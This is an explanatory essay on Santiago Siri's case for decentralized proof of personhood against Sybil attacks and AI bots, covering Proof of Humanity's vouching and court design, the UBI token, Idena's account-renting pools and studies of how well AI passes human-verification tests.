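# Santiago Siri on AI, bots and the need for proof of personhood

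## Who Santiago Siri is and what proof of personhood means

Santiago Siri is an Argentine programmer and political activist. Since 2018 he has argued that online communities need a way to check that each account belongs to one real person, and that no company or state should control the check. Such a check is usually called proof of personhood. Siri co-founded Democracy Earth Foundation, a non-profit that builds voting software, and helped launch Proof of Humanity, a public list of verified people that opened in 2021. He has criticised World ID, an iris-scanning scheme from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

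Suppose 1,000 people vote online on how to spend a common fund, with one account each, and one more person joins with 5,000 accounts. That person casts 83 percent of the 6,000 ballots and can outvote the others five to one, even if they all agree. A real attacker would rarely need so many accounts. If the honest voters split 510 to 490, 21 extra votes for the losing side reverse the result. The tally would look normal in both cases because every account voted once.

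Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many fake identities to gain influence or money. John Douceur described it in a 2002 paper, well before chatbots were a widespread concern. A scheme that pays each member a daily sum, for example, would pay this operator 5,000 times a day.

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an account belongs to a real person who holds no other account in the same system. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, listed the task among cryptocurrency's open problems in 2014. The term dates from 2017, when Maria Borge and colleagues proposed that people gather in person at set times to collect a token, since nobody can be in two places at once.

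Proof of personhood is an attempt to establish that a human holds an account, and holds only one, without revealing the person's name. People often confuse whether a human runs an account, whether it is that human's only account, and who the human is. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle on many sign-up pages, is at best evidence that a human is present, and one person can solve fifty of them to open fifty accounts. A passport check answers all three questions, but it gives the website the person's name.

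Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) define the requirement more precisely in *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, a review of such systems that Siri co-wrote. An identifier has to be "unique", so that no two people share it, and "singular", so that no person can obtain a second one. People who speak of a "unique human" usually mean the singular part, which is what the 5,000 accounts violate. Siddarth and colleagues want a test that is easy for a person to pass once, hard for the same person to pass twice, and hard for AI to pass at all.

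Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a critical essay on Altman's project, describes the Sybil problem as stopping one individual from operating several identities while still respecting anonymity or pseudonymity. A site can establish that a visitor is one person without identifying them, but people easily confuse the two in conversation. Bateman and Pickles (2026), in *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?*, introduce their podcast episode with the difficulty of telling who is human online, and two sentences later ask whether people will have to prove their identities.

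Siddarth and colleagues object to basing proof of personhood on government documents. They write that official identification is a problem for an estimated 1.1 billion people, and that a system relying on it gets its legitimacy from whoever issues the documents. They also object to using Facebook or Google accounts, which already serve as a sort of passport for other websites, because these expose users to surveillance and data theft.

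Even a perfect check covers only the moment of registration. Somebody can pass it honestly and then sell the account or hand it over to software. The review addresses this by proposing an incentive, which is to make membership worth more to its holder than a buyer would pay. All but one of the projects in the review paid, or planned to pay, members a basic income in cryptocurrency. That defence seems fragile because it depends on the currency keeping some value, and because a person who needs cash today may sell anyway.

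### The technical parts

A registry is the list of accounts that a system accepts as belonging to unique people. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep copies of and add to by a shared rule, so that no single computer can rewrite it unnoticed. Putting the registry on a blockchain lets anyone inspect the list, but it does not determine who controls admission. Siddarth and colleagues focus on who has permission to write to the list. If only one organisation does, members have to trust that organisation, however many copies of the list exist.

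A hash is a short string of fixed length that a formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single comma gives a very different one, and nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string. A registry can therefore publish the hash of an applicant's video, store the video elsewhere, and let anyone check later that nobody has swapped it. Hashing doesn't hide short inputs well. An eight-digit identity number has only 100 million possible values, so an ordinary laptop can hash them all and look for the match.

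A biometric is a measurement of the body, such as the shape of a face or the pattern of an iris. Two photographs of the same eye are never identical, so the system can't rely on comparing plain hashes of them and has to measure how alike they are. Unlocking a phone takes one such comparison. Checking whether somebody has already enrolled takes a comparison with everyone on the list, and each one adds a chance of a false match, so a method that works well on a phone can fail badly as a registry. If the chance of a false match is *p* for each comparison, the comparisons are independent and *N* people have enrolled, then a newcomer wrongly matches somebody with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million and a million people enrolled, that is 63 percent.

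Biometrics can be used without identifying anyone by name. Altman's project, called Worldcoin until 2024, at first used its eye scan only to make sure that each user registered just once for free tokens, according to Cryptography Engineering (2023).

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement, such as "I am on the list", without revealing anything else. In a vote, each voter's device could hold a secret that corresponds to one entry in the registry, and prove that the secret matches some entry without showing which. The device would also send a tag computed from the secret and the name of the poll. A second vote in the same poll would produce the same tag, so the count would drop it, but nobody could link one person's tags across different polls. This protects the privacy of the people on the list but doesn't keep fakes off it. If the operator has already registered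 5,000 fakes, he or she can produce a valid proof for each of them.

### Counting computers and counting coins

Cryptocurrencies defend against Sybil attacks by counting something expensive instead of counting accounts. In Bitcoin, computers compete to solve a puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions and collects a reward, the others check the block and build on it, and the chain with the most computing effort counts as the majority decision. Opening 5,000 accounts on one computer adds no computing power, so fake identities gain nothing. This method is called proof of work, or "one CPU, one vote". Its main rival, proof of stake, gives weight to coins instead, so splitting a hundred coins among a hundred wallets adds no weight.

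Neither method counts people, so an operator with 5,000 coins would still outvote 1,000 voters with one coin each by five to one, this time without breaking any rule. Siddarth and colleagues call these systems plutocracies because voting power follows the distribution of wealth. They object mainly to using such systems for government. Weighting votes by resources may work well enough for agreeing on which payments are valid, but they turn to proof of personhood when a community wants each person to have one vote.

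Some voting rules make proof of personhood even more important. Under quadratic voting, casting *n* votes on a question takes *n*² credits, so people can show how much they care, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last. This favors broad support, which someone can fake by splitting credits among many accounts. One account with 100 credits can cast 10 votes, while 100 accounts with one credit each can cast 100.

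### From a political party to a registry

Siri's interest in this subject grew out of elections. He began in the Argentine video game industry, where he made Football Deluxe, and then created Popego, a firm that worked with social media data, according to Decentralized Justice's *Episode 6* (2020), a podcast interview. In 2012 he co-founded the Partido de la Red, or Net Party, which planned to elect representatives who would vote in the legislature as citizens had decided online. The party developed DemocracyOS, open-source software that let people debate and vote on bills before the legislature and propose their own.

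The party ran for the Buenos Aires city legislature in October 2013 and won about 21,000 votes, too few for a seat. The city's statistics office, in *Participación Ciudadana. Elecciones 2013* (2014), put its share at 1.2 percent of about 1.87 million valid votes, which would make the total slightly higher. Support ranged from 0.6 percent in two districts to 1.9 percent in the one that includes Belgrano and Núñez. After the election the party worked with the legislature on Demos, a website where residents could choose the bills they thought most relevant from a list of twenty.

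Such a party runs into the Sybil problem because a legislator who obeys an online vote is only as representative as the list of people allowed to take part in it. A city can use the state's electoral roll, but a community spread over several countries has no such roll. This is an interpretation of the party's design, whereas Siri's own explanation for moving on is about politics. He came to think that conventional politics would change him before he could change it, according to the summary of his story in The Defiant's podcast episode *Identity is The One Vulnerability Being Exploited Across All Systems*, whose title is a quotation from him.

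Random House published Siri's book *Hacktivismo* in 2015. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backed Democracy Earth Foundation, reports in its profile *Democracy Earth* that Siri founded the organization with Pia Mancini and Guido Vilariño in 2015, while the Decentralized Justice account implies 2014. The foundation built voting tools for cryptocurrency networks, ran shadow referendums for activists, and supplied a quadratic vote to Colorado's House of Representatives. Colorado's legislators are a small group of known people, so nobody there could have voted from extra accounts the way anybody could on an open network.

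By 2019 the foundation was working directly on identity. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Turing Impossible Identity Protocol* lists a $228,930 grant for a project, directed by Siri, to build a network in which each node stands for one human. It dates the project from August 2019 to February 2020. The review with Siddarth and two other co-authors followed later in 2020, and Proof of Humanity opened in 2021.

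Biographies are imprecise about who did what on Proof of Humanity. Devcon's *Santiago Siri*, a speaker profile from an Ethereum conference, credits Democracy Earth with launching it, and Buenos Aires Times' *Santiago Siri* (2023) calls him its former director. Developers at Kleros, a project that runs an online court for settling disputes, built the registry's software. Democracy Earth's contribution was the UBI token, a cryptocurrency named after universal basic income that goes continuously to everyone on the registry. The World Economic Forum's *Santiago Siri* also lists him as a partner in Bitex, a bitcoin company. Readers may want to know about this commercial interest when he recommends blockchains, though it does not make his arguments wrong.

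### What there is to go on

Siri has never set out his position on proof of personhood in a single full-length work. The nearest thing is *Humans on the Blockchain* (Siri, 2018), an essay for the cryptocurrency news site CoinDesk that presented crypto as a defence against AI. He also gave conference talks on voting through programs on Ethereum (*Post Nation-State Governance*) and, in 2022, on basic income. The 2020 review is the most careful text with his name on it, but he was the third of four authors and Paula Berman, a colleague at Democracy Earth, was the corresponding author, so it is evidence only of what he was willing to sign.

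The other sources are interviews, which need to be read carefully. A CriptoNoticias report on a conversation about Worldcoin between Siri and the broadcaster Mario Pergolini mixes Siri's words with the reporter's paraphrase of his views, and some of the more colourful claims are not direct quotes. In an October 2023 interview with the Buenos Aires Times, Siri talked at length about AI in relation to work. He felt "seriously threatened" as a programmer and thought AI might help pay for a basic income. He did not mention bots or fake accounts.

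After 2024 he continues to speak about AI, but says very little about identity. Fabbretti (2026), in *Santiago Siri anticipa la próxima revolución empresarial*, reports his views on AI agents and simulated supply chains in logistics. On a streaming programme in September, he discussed AI's disruptive effects and the difficulty of leading through them (El Cronista, *Entre el “Armagedón” tecnológico y el optimismo argentino*, 2026). In October, at an industry fair in the Patagonian city of Comodoro Rivadavia, he told a newspaper that fear is a natural reaction to change and that he chooses to see the glass as half full (Diario Jornada, *Santiago Siri*, 2026). Most of his known statements on proof of personhood are therefore several years old, and he published the CoinDesk essay almost four years before ChatGPT appeared.

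## Siri's argument that AI makes human verification necessary

Siri set out his case in December 2018, in an essay for CoinDesk's review of the year. Siri thought that Bitcoin's "one CPU, one vote" had led a whole industry to build its governance around machines. If AI is as dangerous as Elon Musk and Sam Altman kept warning, he asked, why risk giving it the political power of these networks? The argument is spread over the essay, among digressions on Facebook and the Peace of Westphalia, but it goes roughly like this:

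1. Blockchain networks give votes to computers or coins, so an AI that controlled enough of them would have political power.
2. Facebook and Google have managed to establish who is who online, but their users pay for it with their privacy.
3. Whoever controls the list of voters can manipulate an election.
4. So people need a list that records every human once and belongs to nobody.

The weakest step in Siri's argument is the one from computers to AI. A mining computer votes the way its owner sets it up to vote, so counting computers gives power to people who can afford them. Siri made this point himself in 2021, when he told The Defiant that "whales", the holders of very large sums, make the real decisions on Ethereum while everyone else pretends. That complaint is about wealth and would hold even without AI. The stronger reason AI matters is that it lets one owner run thousands of accounts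 that each look like a person.

Siri had first-hand evidence that voter lists can be manipulated. His group ran its early online votes from an ordinary server, and he found that whoever controlled it could slow some people's registration and speed up others', possibly enough to swing a result. He also described two attacks from outside. In Buenos Aires, 14 parties each put one bill to an online vote, and the left-wing Workers' Party added 6,000 fake accounts with odd names, all from one internet address. In Hong Kong, his group held a vote over the messaging app Telegram in 2016 or 2017 that drew 800,000 participants, 600,000 of them from a Chinese address.

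The group had anchored the Hong Kong votes in Bitcoin by combining the ballots' hashes into a single hash and writing it into a transaction. This made ballots hard to alter afterwards but didn't keep out fake ones, which probably made up three-quarters of the total. These are Siri's recollections, and an internet address is weak evidence of who was behind an attack. Neither attack seems to have needed AI.

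It also doesn't follow that the list should have no owner, because others can watch the owner, as rival parties do when they check an electoral roll. Siri responds partly by pointing to the people whom states leave out. Organisations of excluded workers in Latin America told him that 10 to 15 percent of their members had no legal identity, because their parents had never registered or had abandoned them. That is a good reason to want a list besides the state's, but it doesn't establish who should run it.

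### The design of 2018

An applicant to Siri's proposed network would start by recording a video. Siri called this a "Turing-impossible proof", meaning evidence of humanity that people can judge easily but machines cannot. His example was a video birth certificate he had made for his daughter Roma.

The applicant would then publish only the video's hash on a blockchain to timestamp it, and could keep the video private. Somebody still has to watch the video to judge it, so presumably the applicant would show it only to the validators, though Siri doesn't address this.

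Existing members would judge applicants, and the more trusted members would do more of the judging. Siri suggested ranking members with an algorithm such as PageRank, which Google developed for web pages. PageRank gives more weight to links from highly ranked pages, and it can similarly give more weight to highly ranked people when members vouch for each other. Siri had used it in 2009 to weight retweets for a virtual currency called Whuffie Bank. Once enough validators approved an applicant's video, its score would cross a threshold and the network would mark the applicant as human. Validators would stake tokens, and anyone who found a fake on the list could claim the stake as a bounty. Siri wanted people to do this policing because he thought leaving it entirely to algorithms would take control away from humans.

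He then warned that reputation algorithms, which were part of his own proposal, are really "centralization algorithms". Newcomers seek approval from high-ranking members because it is worth more, and those who get in that way are likely to endorse the same members, raising those members' rank further. After a while, a few members decide who counts as human. They can use their position to buy other members, and a briber has only a few people to pay.

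His remedy was a lottery to choose who validates next, in which a larger stake means a smaller chance. Siri gives no formula, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose a member's chance is inversely proportional to their stake, and Ana has staked 30 tokens and Bruno 10. Ana then has a 25 percent chance of judging the next applicant and Bruno has 75 percent. Under proof of stake, Ana would have the 75 percent chance. If Bruno wins and adds 10 tokens to back his verdict, his chance falls to 60 percent. If he wins again and adds another 10, he and Ana have equal chances. Siri expected members to use their turns on their families first, since each validation would make the next one less likely.

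Because the lottery favours small stakes, it rewards people for splitting their tokens among several accounts, which proof of stake doesn't do. Siri doesn't discuss this weakness. If Ana splits her 30 tokens among three accounts, each account has the same chance as Bruno, and she wins 75 percent of the draws instead of 25. The lottery can spread power only if the list is already free of duplicates, which is what the system is supposed to achieve.

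Proof of Humanity later limited influential members more simply, by processing each person's vouches one at a time. "The more influential I become, the less influential I become," Siri told The Defiant.

Siri made the argument again in October 2019 at Devcon 5, an Ethereum conference (its archive wrongly dates the talk to December 2026). In the abstract of *Machine Learning Resistance for Human Rights on the Blockchain*, he listed addictive algorithms, bots and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) among the "exploits" that expose society to political manipulation. He promised strategies to keep the new protocols free from AI. He hadn't used the word "deepfake" in the 2018 essay, but he had written that the format of the proof should always stay open to debate, because growing computing power would eventually get machines past the "uncanny valley", where an almost-human face looks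 wrong to people.

### Whether machines can pass

In 2020, people still did much better than AI at FLIP, a picture puzzle that the Idena network uses to admit members. Each puzzle shows four images in two different orders, only one of which tells a sensible story. In a review that year, Siddarth, Siri and their colleagues reported that people got 95 percent right and AI teams 60 to 76 percent, where guessing would give 50. They hoped that puzzles made by humans would resist AI longer than puzzles generated by software, but they left open whether FLIP could withstand further progress in AI. They also thought remote video checks might work only as long as deepfakes still looked wrong.

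Five years later, in *FLIP Reasoning Challenge* (2025), the best single model solved 77.9 percent of the puzzles and a combination of 15 models solved 85.2 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for people. Newer models have probably closed more of the gap. But an attacker doesn't need a bot that matches people. A bot that solves 77.9 percent of puzzles would get all six in an Idena session right about 22 percent of the time, if its mistakes are independent. An attacker with 5,000 accounts would get about 1,100 of them through with perfect scores.

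Siri chose video for verification, and AI can now make convincing fake videos. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed student volunteers five-second silent clips of one person speaking and asked whether each was real. The volunteers caught 52.6 percent of the fakes and mistook 24 percent of the real clips for fakes, so they weren't simply guessing. But they caught only 25.2 percent of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-source model, made from a single image, about the same rate at which they suspected real clips. Each clip took about three minutes to make on one graphics processor. A forger with someone's photograph could use the same method to fool a registry.

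Several detection programs also performed close to chance. Retraining one of them on fakes from a newer generator made it much better at catching fakes from three of the four commercial systems, so retraining may restore some of the software's accuracy. Applicants to Proof of Humanity also have to speak and show an address, which may make a fake easier to spot than in a silent five-second clip.

Being more suspicious also leads to errors. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers of historical, film and nature clips recognised only 43 percent of the videos that AI had generated from text, and correctly identified just 64 percent of the real footage. They leaned towards calling videos fake, a bias that would shut real people out of a registry.

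People can mistake an AI for a human even on a live call, which might seem safer than a recording. Parolari reported in October, in *Una IA ya puede mirarte, interrumpirte y hacerte creer que es humana* (2026), that an AI on a video call had convinced 48 percent of the people who talked to it that it was human. The figure comes from *Griffin*, a 1 October announcement by Tavus, the company that built the AI. Tavus put 54 people, who expected to meet another person, on a one-minute call about what they were looking forward to that year. Afterwards, 26 of them said they believed they had talked to a real person. With so few participants, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 61 percent. That is still a big increase from the company's previous system, which had fooled one person in 41.

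But the participants had no particular reason to be suspicious, whereas someone checking applicants to a registry would be looking for fakes. Parolari also cites a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, on which the Tavus system scored highest among the AIs but below humans. It got 3.73 out of 5 for perception, against 4.20 for humans, and 3.83 for the sound and picture it produced, against 3.92 for humans.

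Suspicion doesn't help people much in spotting an AI in a written conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time and then decide which was which. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Without a persona, the figure fell to 36 percent, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*.

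CAPTCHAs have held up somewhat better, at least the kind that checks how a visitor solves the puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten types of interactive puzzle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90 percent of them on clean pages. When the test also required a plausible trail of clicks and drags, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 45 percent, and Claude fell to 24 percent. A bot that succeeds 45 percent of the time is still useful to its owner if it can try again, and these models were from the first half of 2026.

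People who want fake accounts can also buy the text-message verification needed to open them. Sellers provide it from farms of SIM cards, and University of Cambridge researchers track the price. Their index covers more than 500 platforms, and buyers often use the accounts for "bot armies" that imitate real people (Euronews, 2025). According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), the average price was $0.08 for Facebook, $0.10 for X and Instagram, and $0.12 for Amazon. At $0.10 each, verifying 5,000 accounts costs $500.

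These prices support Siri's view that an account is no evidence of a separate person. They fit less well with his view of who should do the checking, because fake accounts are expensive in Japan and Australia, which the Cambridge researchers attribute to SIM costs and photo ID rules. Photo ID checks normally depend on the state.

It was reasonable in 2018 to assume that machines couldn't pass such a test, but that assumption no longer holds for short videos or text chats. As AI improves, verification becomes more necessary, but Siri's preferred test also becomes easier to beat. He allowed for a change of format but didn't say what could replace video. Altman's project tries to solve the same problem by scanning irises.

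### What a verified account proves

If a test did keep every machine out, a spammer who wanted 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 people, which is much harder than finding $500. But the registry doesn't show that a person wrote what an account posts. The holder can paste in text from a chatbot, give the account's keys to an AI agent or rent them to a stranger without changing the registry entry. This may not matter much in a vote if the holder still decides how to vote, but it matters a good deal for what Siri called a "frontier between ourselves and internet AI".

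Idena is a good example of how widespread account renting can become. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman followed the network from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022 in *Compressed to 0*. Every one to three weeks, all members went online at the same time and had two minutes to solve six FLIP puzzles. Few people could finish two sets in that time, so almost everyone was limited to one account, and bots didn't pass. Idena also made accounts hard to sell by locking 20 percent of each member's earnings and closing the account if the member withdrew that money. A seller could take the buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money, so buyers had little reason to trust sellers.

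People found a way around this by forming pools. Some pools were cooperatives, but most were run by "puppeteers", who at best paid members to turn up and solve the puzzles, and who kept access to the keys to the members' accounts. The rewards were as low as $2 to $14 for half an hour's work, but an operator with many accounts could collect them many times over. By May 2022, 23 entities, less than 0.6 percent of the total, controlled at least about 40 percent of the accounts and the distribution of about 48 percent of the rewards. Three of them controlled about 19 percent of the accounts and 24 percent of the rewards. If each account had one vote, those three would cast about 19 percent of the votes, even though nearly every account would belong to a different real person.

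Nikulin founded Idena, and he and Berman held its tokens, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. The pools' operators were people, so the study isn't direct evidence about AI agents. But an agent could presumably run rented accounts more cheaply than a person.

Siri had partly foreseen this in the 2020 review, where he and his co-authors warned that markets in false identities might one day test Idena's incentives. At that time the network had about 4,000 members and paid them $50 to $60 a month. These payments made other people's accounts worth controlling. That is awkward for Siri's own project, because he told The Defiant that the UBI token was an important incentive for people to join Proof of Humanity.

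### Siri's wider view of AI

Besides fakes, Siri has long worried about AI's effect on jobs. In 2021 he told The Defiant that automation would push people out of both manual and office jobs, and that a basic income could be their safety net. By October 2023 job loss seemed to be his main concern. He told the Buenos Aires Times that virtually no sector would escape AI. He also praised Elon Musk's plans to make Twitter a place for free speech, without mentioning its bots.

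Three years later he sounded calmer about work. He told Diario Jornada in October 2026 that human needs are infinite, so new kinds of jobs will probably appear to meet them. He described the limits of AI with a line borrowed from a philosopher: it can see you but can't look at you. Anyone can film a child's football match, Siri said, but for the child that isn't the same as having a father watch. This difference between people and machines depends on a relationship, so it would be much harder for a registry to test than the kind he wanted in 2018, which other members of a network could check on video.

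I found no statement by Siri on proof of personhood from 2025 or 2026, though he may have made one in a talk or on a podcast.

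## Proof of Humanity: how the decentralized registry works and how it fared

In the 2020 review that Siri co-signed, Siddarth and colleagues asked "Who verifies the verifier?" A passport office, for example, could issue passports to people who don't exist. They proposed that members judge each applicant, and lose something if they judge badly, rather than looking for an authority that needs no checking. The problem of verifying the verifier is the best argument for a decentralized registry, because outsiders can inspect and challenge every entry. They usually can't tell whether a company has added fake people to a private list.

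Siddarth and colleagues wanted a registry to keep out fakes, to let people control their identities without a central third party, and to reveal no personal information. These aims conflict because the obvious way to catch someone registering twice is to compare applicants, which requires somebody to see their faces or other data. An office could do that in private, but everyone would have to trust it.

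The review compared seven systems. Two of them have "DAO" in their names or depend on DAOs (decentralized autonomous organizations), which are groups that make decisions by online vote and carry them out through blockchain programs.

| System | Members in 2020 | What an applicant provides | Main weakness in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idena | 4,012 | Answers to picture puzzles at a set time | Frequent sessions; AI might learn the puzzles |
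| Humanity DAO | about 640 | A social media profile and a fee | Reliance on Twitter; closed after attacks |
| Proof of Humanity | not yet open | Photo, video, deposit and a vouch | Exposure of members' biometrics |
| Upala | prototype only | Membership of a group that pools money | Advantage for the rich; risk of a mass exit |
| BrightID | 556 | Links to people the network already trusts | Dependence on a small founding network |
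| Duniter | 2,801 | Vouches from five members | Slow growth, mostly around France |
| Equality Protocol | 529 | Membership of DAOs | Advantage for the rich; biased ratings |

Siddarth and colleagues considered only Idena fully decentralized and private, but a few operators later took control of many of its members' accounts. Four of the seven systems they reviewed depended mainly on vouching. The review found no evidence that vouching works against someone who attacks in several ways at once, for example by making real friends under different names in groups that never meet. Siri and his co-authors also criticised the Equality Protocol, which his own foundation had developed.

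Humanity DAO was the earlier project most similar to Proof of Humanity, which Siri later helped launch. Its members voted on applicants, but its creators could barely change the program after launch. One attack made it prohibitively expensive to join, and the project closed in January 2020, eight months after it opened. The designers of Proof of Humanity made its rules easier to change by letting members vote on them, but this also gave members something to fight over.

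### Joining the registry

TIME's *How Blockchain Could Solve the Problem of Digital Identity* credits Clément Lesaege and Federico Ast of Kleros as the registry's main founders. The first version opened on Ethereum on 10 March 2021. Applicants uploaded a name or nickname, a photograph of their face and a short video. In the video, they held up their Ethereum wallet address and certified that they were real humans and not already on the registry.

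She also put down a deposit of 0.18 ETH, Ethereum's currency, which she would get back if nobody successfully challenged her. The amount changed over time. Santens's *Proof of Humanity and the Universal Basic Income Coin* puts it at 0.128 ETH, or about $540, in late 2021, and it was 0.157 ETH, or about $400, when TIME reported on the project in January 2022. Siri acknowledged to The Defiant that not everyone in developing countries could afford the deposit, though applicants could ask others to fund it.

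Next, one person on the registry had to vouch for her. The design document, *Proof of Humanity*, told members to vouch only for people they had physically met, but Santens suggested that applicants without a contact could join a Zoom meeting. Each member's vouches counted one at a time, so a queue of 30 would take about 15 weeks to clear.

For the next three and a half days, anyone could put down a deposit and challenge Carla's application. The challenger had to argue that she was already registered, had died, didn't exist or had made a mistake in her submission. The case then went to Kleros' online court, which draws jurors from people who stake its token, PNK. People who stake more are more likely to be selected, and jurors who vote against the majority can lose money. The losing side could appeal for up to seven rounds, paying more each time. If Carla lost, her deposit went to the challenger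 and the jurors.

The registry listed an applicant if nobody challenged her or if she won the challenge. In the first version, listings expired, initially after six months and later after a year, so that dead people and undetected fakes would eventually drop off. If jurors decided that an applicant was a duplicate or didn't exist, the registry also removed everyone who had vouched for that applicant.

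The second version keeps most of this procedure. According to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ*, applicants still need one vouch and go through a 3.5-day challenge period, and listings last a year. Members lose their place if they vouched for someone the court rejects for a Sybil attack or identity theft. Applicants can now pay the deposit in ETH or xDAI, a dollar-linked currency on the cheaper Gnosis blockchain, according to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity 2.0 Tutorial*.

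The penalty for false vouching makes it harder for a forger to use fake members to admit more fakes. Suppose each application needs *v* vouches and a fake gets through with probability *p*. A success gives the forger one more account, while a failure removes the *v* accounts that vouched. The average gain per attempt is *p* − *v*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* is greater than *v*/(1 + *v*), the threshold given in the design document. With one vouch, as in both versions, the forger has to succeed more than half the time to gain accounts on average. With the five that Duniter requires, the threshold would be 83 percent.

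A forger who never failed could double the number of fakes every three and a half days and pass 5,000 within seven weeks, though each round would tie up twice as much money in deposits as the last. Ast said in September 2021 that Kleros had found no duplicates, according to CriptoNoticias (2021). That is encouraging but weak evidence, because duplicates could have gone unnoticed. Kate Sills, a software engineer, told TIME that people could easily register several times by changing their facial hair or makeup.

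The court mostly caught honest mistakes. Challengers accused about one applicant in 20 of an incorrect submission and rarely gave any other reason, according to the forum post *On PoHs ugly judicial underbelly and a way forward* (ptaq, 2022), which attributes the figure to data from Siri. ptaq estimated that honest applicants had lost about 80 ETH in total, or roughly 450 to 600 deposits. Siri himself was off the registry for a week because his video didn't show the last six or seven characters of his address. Ast asked whether anyone could imagine Facebook removing Mark Zuckerberg's profile and saw such cases as equality before the law, although losing a deposit hurts a poor applicant much more than it hurts a founder.

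Siri wanted to reach people whom states leave out, but some people cannot register. Kleros excludes people whose religion forbids them to show their face and people who are physically unable to speak, because the court may need faces and voices to find duplicates.

### The UBI token

The UBI token was Siri's part of the project. Each listed person receives one UBI an hour, which the program creates from nothing. The payments were meant to make people value their place in the registry too much to sell it or risk losing it by vouching falsely. In the forum debate *HIP 48*, one member argued that even $100 a year would make people less willing to record a video for somebody else's benefit. That seems plausible, but the tokens are worth just as much to someone who buys the account.

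Their value also varied widely. About 50 days after launch, Siri told The Defiant that the token had always provided at least $100 or $200 a month. By September 2021 it traded at $0.039, making the monthly payment about $28, while Siri was hoping for $200 to $300. In October Vitalik Buterin bought about $200,000 worth and destroyed it, cutting the supply by almost 10 percent. According to Santens, the price jumped from $0.04 to over $2 and then settled around $0.12.

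By January 2022 the UBI token's price had fallen to about 7 cents, making the monthly payment worth $50, and TIME reported that the withdrawal fee sometimes exceeded a month's payment. Siri told the magazine that 14,000 users had accrued over $50 million worth of UBI. But even if all of them had joined on the first day, they would have received about 109 million tokens, worth less than $8 million at that month's price. He may have valued the tokens at the higher prices of earlier months.

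New UBI tokens kept pushing the price down. Each person received one token an hour, so 14,000 people received 336,000 a day, and buyers would have had to spend about $23,500 a day to buy them all at 7 cents each. Siri's main remedy was a set of vaults in which people deposited other currencies and gave up part of the interest to buy and destroy UBI. The vault for ether held at most 400 ETH. If it earned 10 percent a year and half of that went on UBI, it would have bought about $140 worth a day, far less than the value of the new tokens, though not everyone sold theirs.

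Siri also tried to make the token worth holding by giving its owners votes. *Creation of the UBI DAO* (santisiri, RustyTheGamer and colleagues, 2021) proposed putting the token under a separate organization, and members approved it by 148 votes to 1 in August 2021. Only registered people could vote in the new organization, and their voting power was the square root of their holdings, so someone with 10,000 UBI had ten times the votes of someone with 100. This was a compromise for Siri, a campaigner against plutocracy, but a milder one than giving every token a vote.

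Enrolment slowed after a fast start. The registry had nearly 5,000 people within two months and was adding about 1,000 every ten days. At that rate, it would have reached about 58,000 by October 2022. That month, Siri (2022) put the number of people receiving the token at almost 20,000 in *Universal Basic Income for Humanity*. *Proof of Humanity*, a European University Institute study by Cossar, Merk and colleagues (2024), reports over 17,000 registrants within two years.

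### Faces in public

Siddarth and colleagues, including Siri, warned about privacy months before Siri helped launch the registry. They called the video selfie "effectively a biometrics" and expected it to put many people off. Siri's own 2018 design had let applicants keep the video private and publish only its hash.

The registry shows the video to everyone, next to a wallet address. Anyone who recognises Carla can look up how much money that wallet holds and every payment it has made. CriptoNoticias reported that at launch some users called the project a honeypot for identifying owners of cryptocurrency. Kleros advises applicants to open a new wallet and fund it from an exchange. This avoids linking the video to the wallet that holds their savings, but their face and voice stay public, and removing a profile doesn't delete copies other people have made.

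Siri defended the public videos as a necessary drawback of decentralization. "We need to compare people's faces so that anyone can audit the profiles," he told TIME. He admitted he wished for a better trade-off, but he thought iris scanning would be a much worse one.

The design document included a way to act anonymously after registering. A batch of, say, 100 members would each submit a cryptographic key. Each member could then anonymously approve one new account, using a signature that works much like the zero-knowledge proof in a secret vote. Carla could use the new account without linking it to her face, but she would still have to publish her video first.

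### The fight over the court

Kleros promised in its launch announcement, *Proof of Humanity*, that users would keep full control over the network. Soon afterwards it handed the registry to a DAO in which each person could cast or delegate one vote. The DAO controlled the registry's programs, the UBI token and a treasury of four million UBI, according to MEDLab's case study *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026). Members also set up a Mission Board, which included Siri and Lesaege, to carry out decisions that the software couldn't enforce.

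But the court still belonged to PNK holders. A juror needed at least 8,700 PNK, worth about $260 at the price in ptaq's post. ptaq argued that Kleros had a conflict of interest because it earned fees from disputes over other people's mistakes, and that the court could overrule a community of equals. ptaq wanted registered people to serve as jurors, with UBI as their stake. ptaq made the fullest case against Kleros on the forum and, like Siri, objected to voting by wealth.

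Defenders of Kleros replied that a registry can't safely rely on its own members to decide who belongs on it. An attacker who recruited enough people, or controlled their accounts, could fill the jury and admit more of them. An attacker who bought up PNK to corrupt the court would at least lose money when the token's price fell. One defender in the HIP 48 debate added that governments can force citizens to do jury duty, whereas an online registry has to pay jurors. I think this last argument is the harder one to answer, though it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

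The two sides clashed most directly over HIP-55, a proposal put to a member vote. Lesaege wanted the court to be able to remove groups of accounts that a "puppeteer" seemed to control. Opponents objected that jurors could act on suspicion alone. A poster in *Should we fork?* warned that PNK holders could "wipe out whole clusters of people who voted against them". Lesaege's supporters thought that rejecting the proposal left the registry open to capture. Both dangers were real, because paid puppets and a group of friends who vote alike can look the same on a blockchain.

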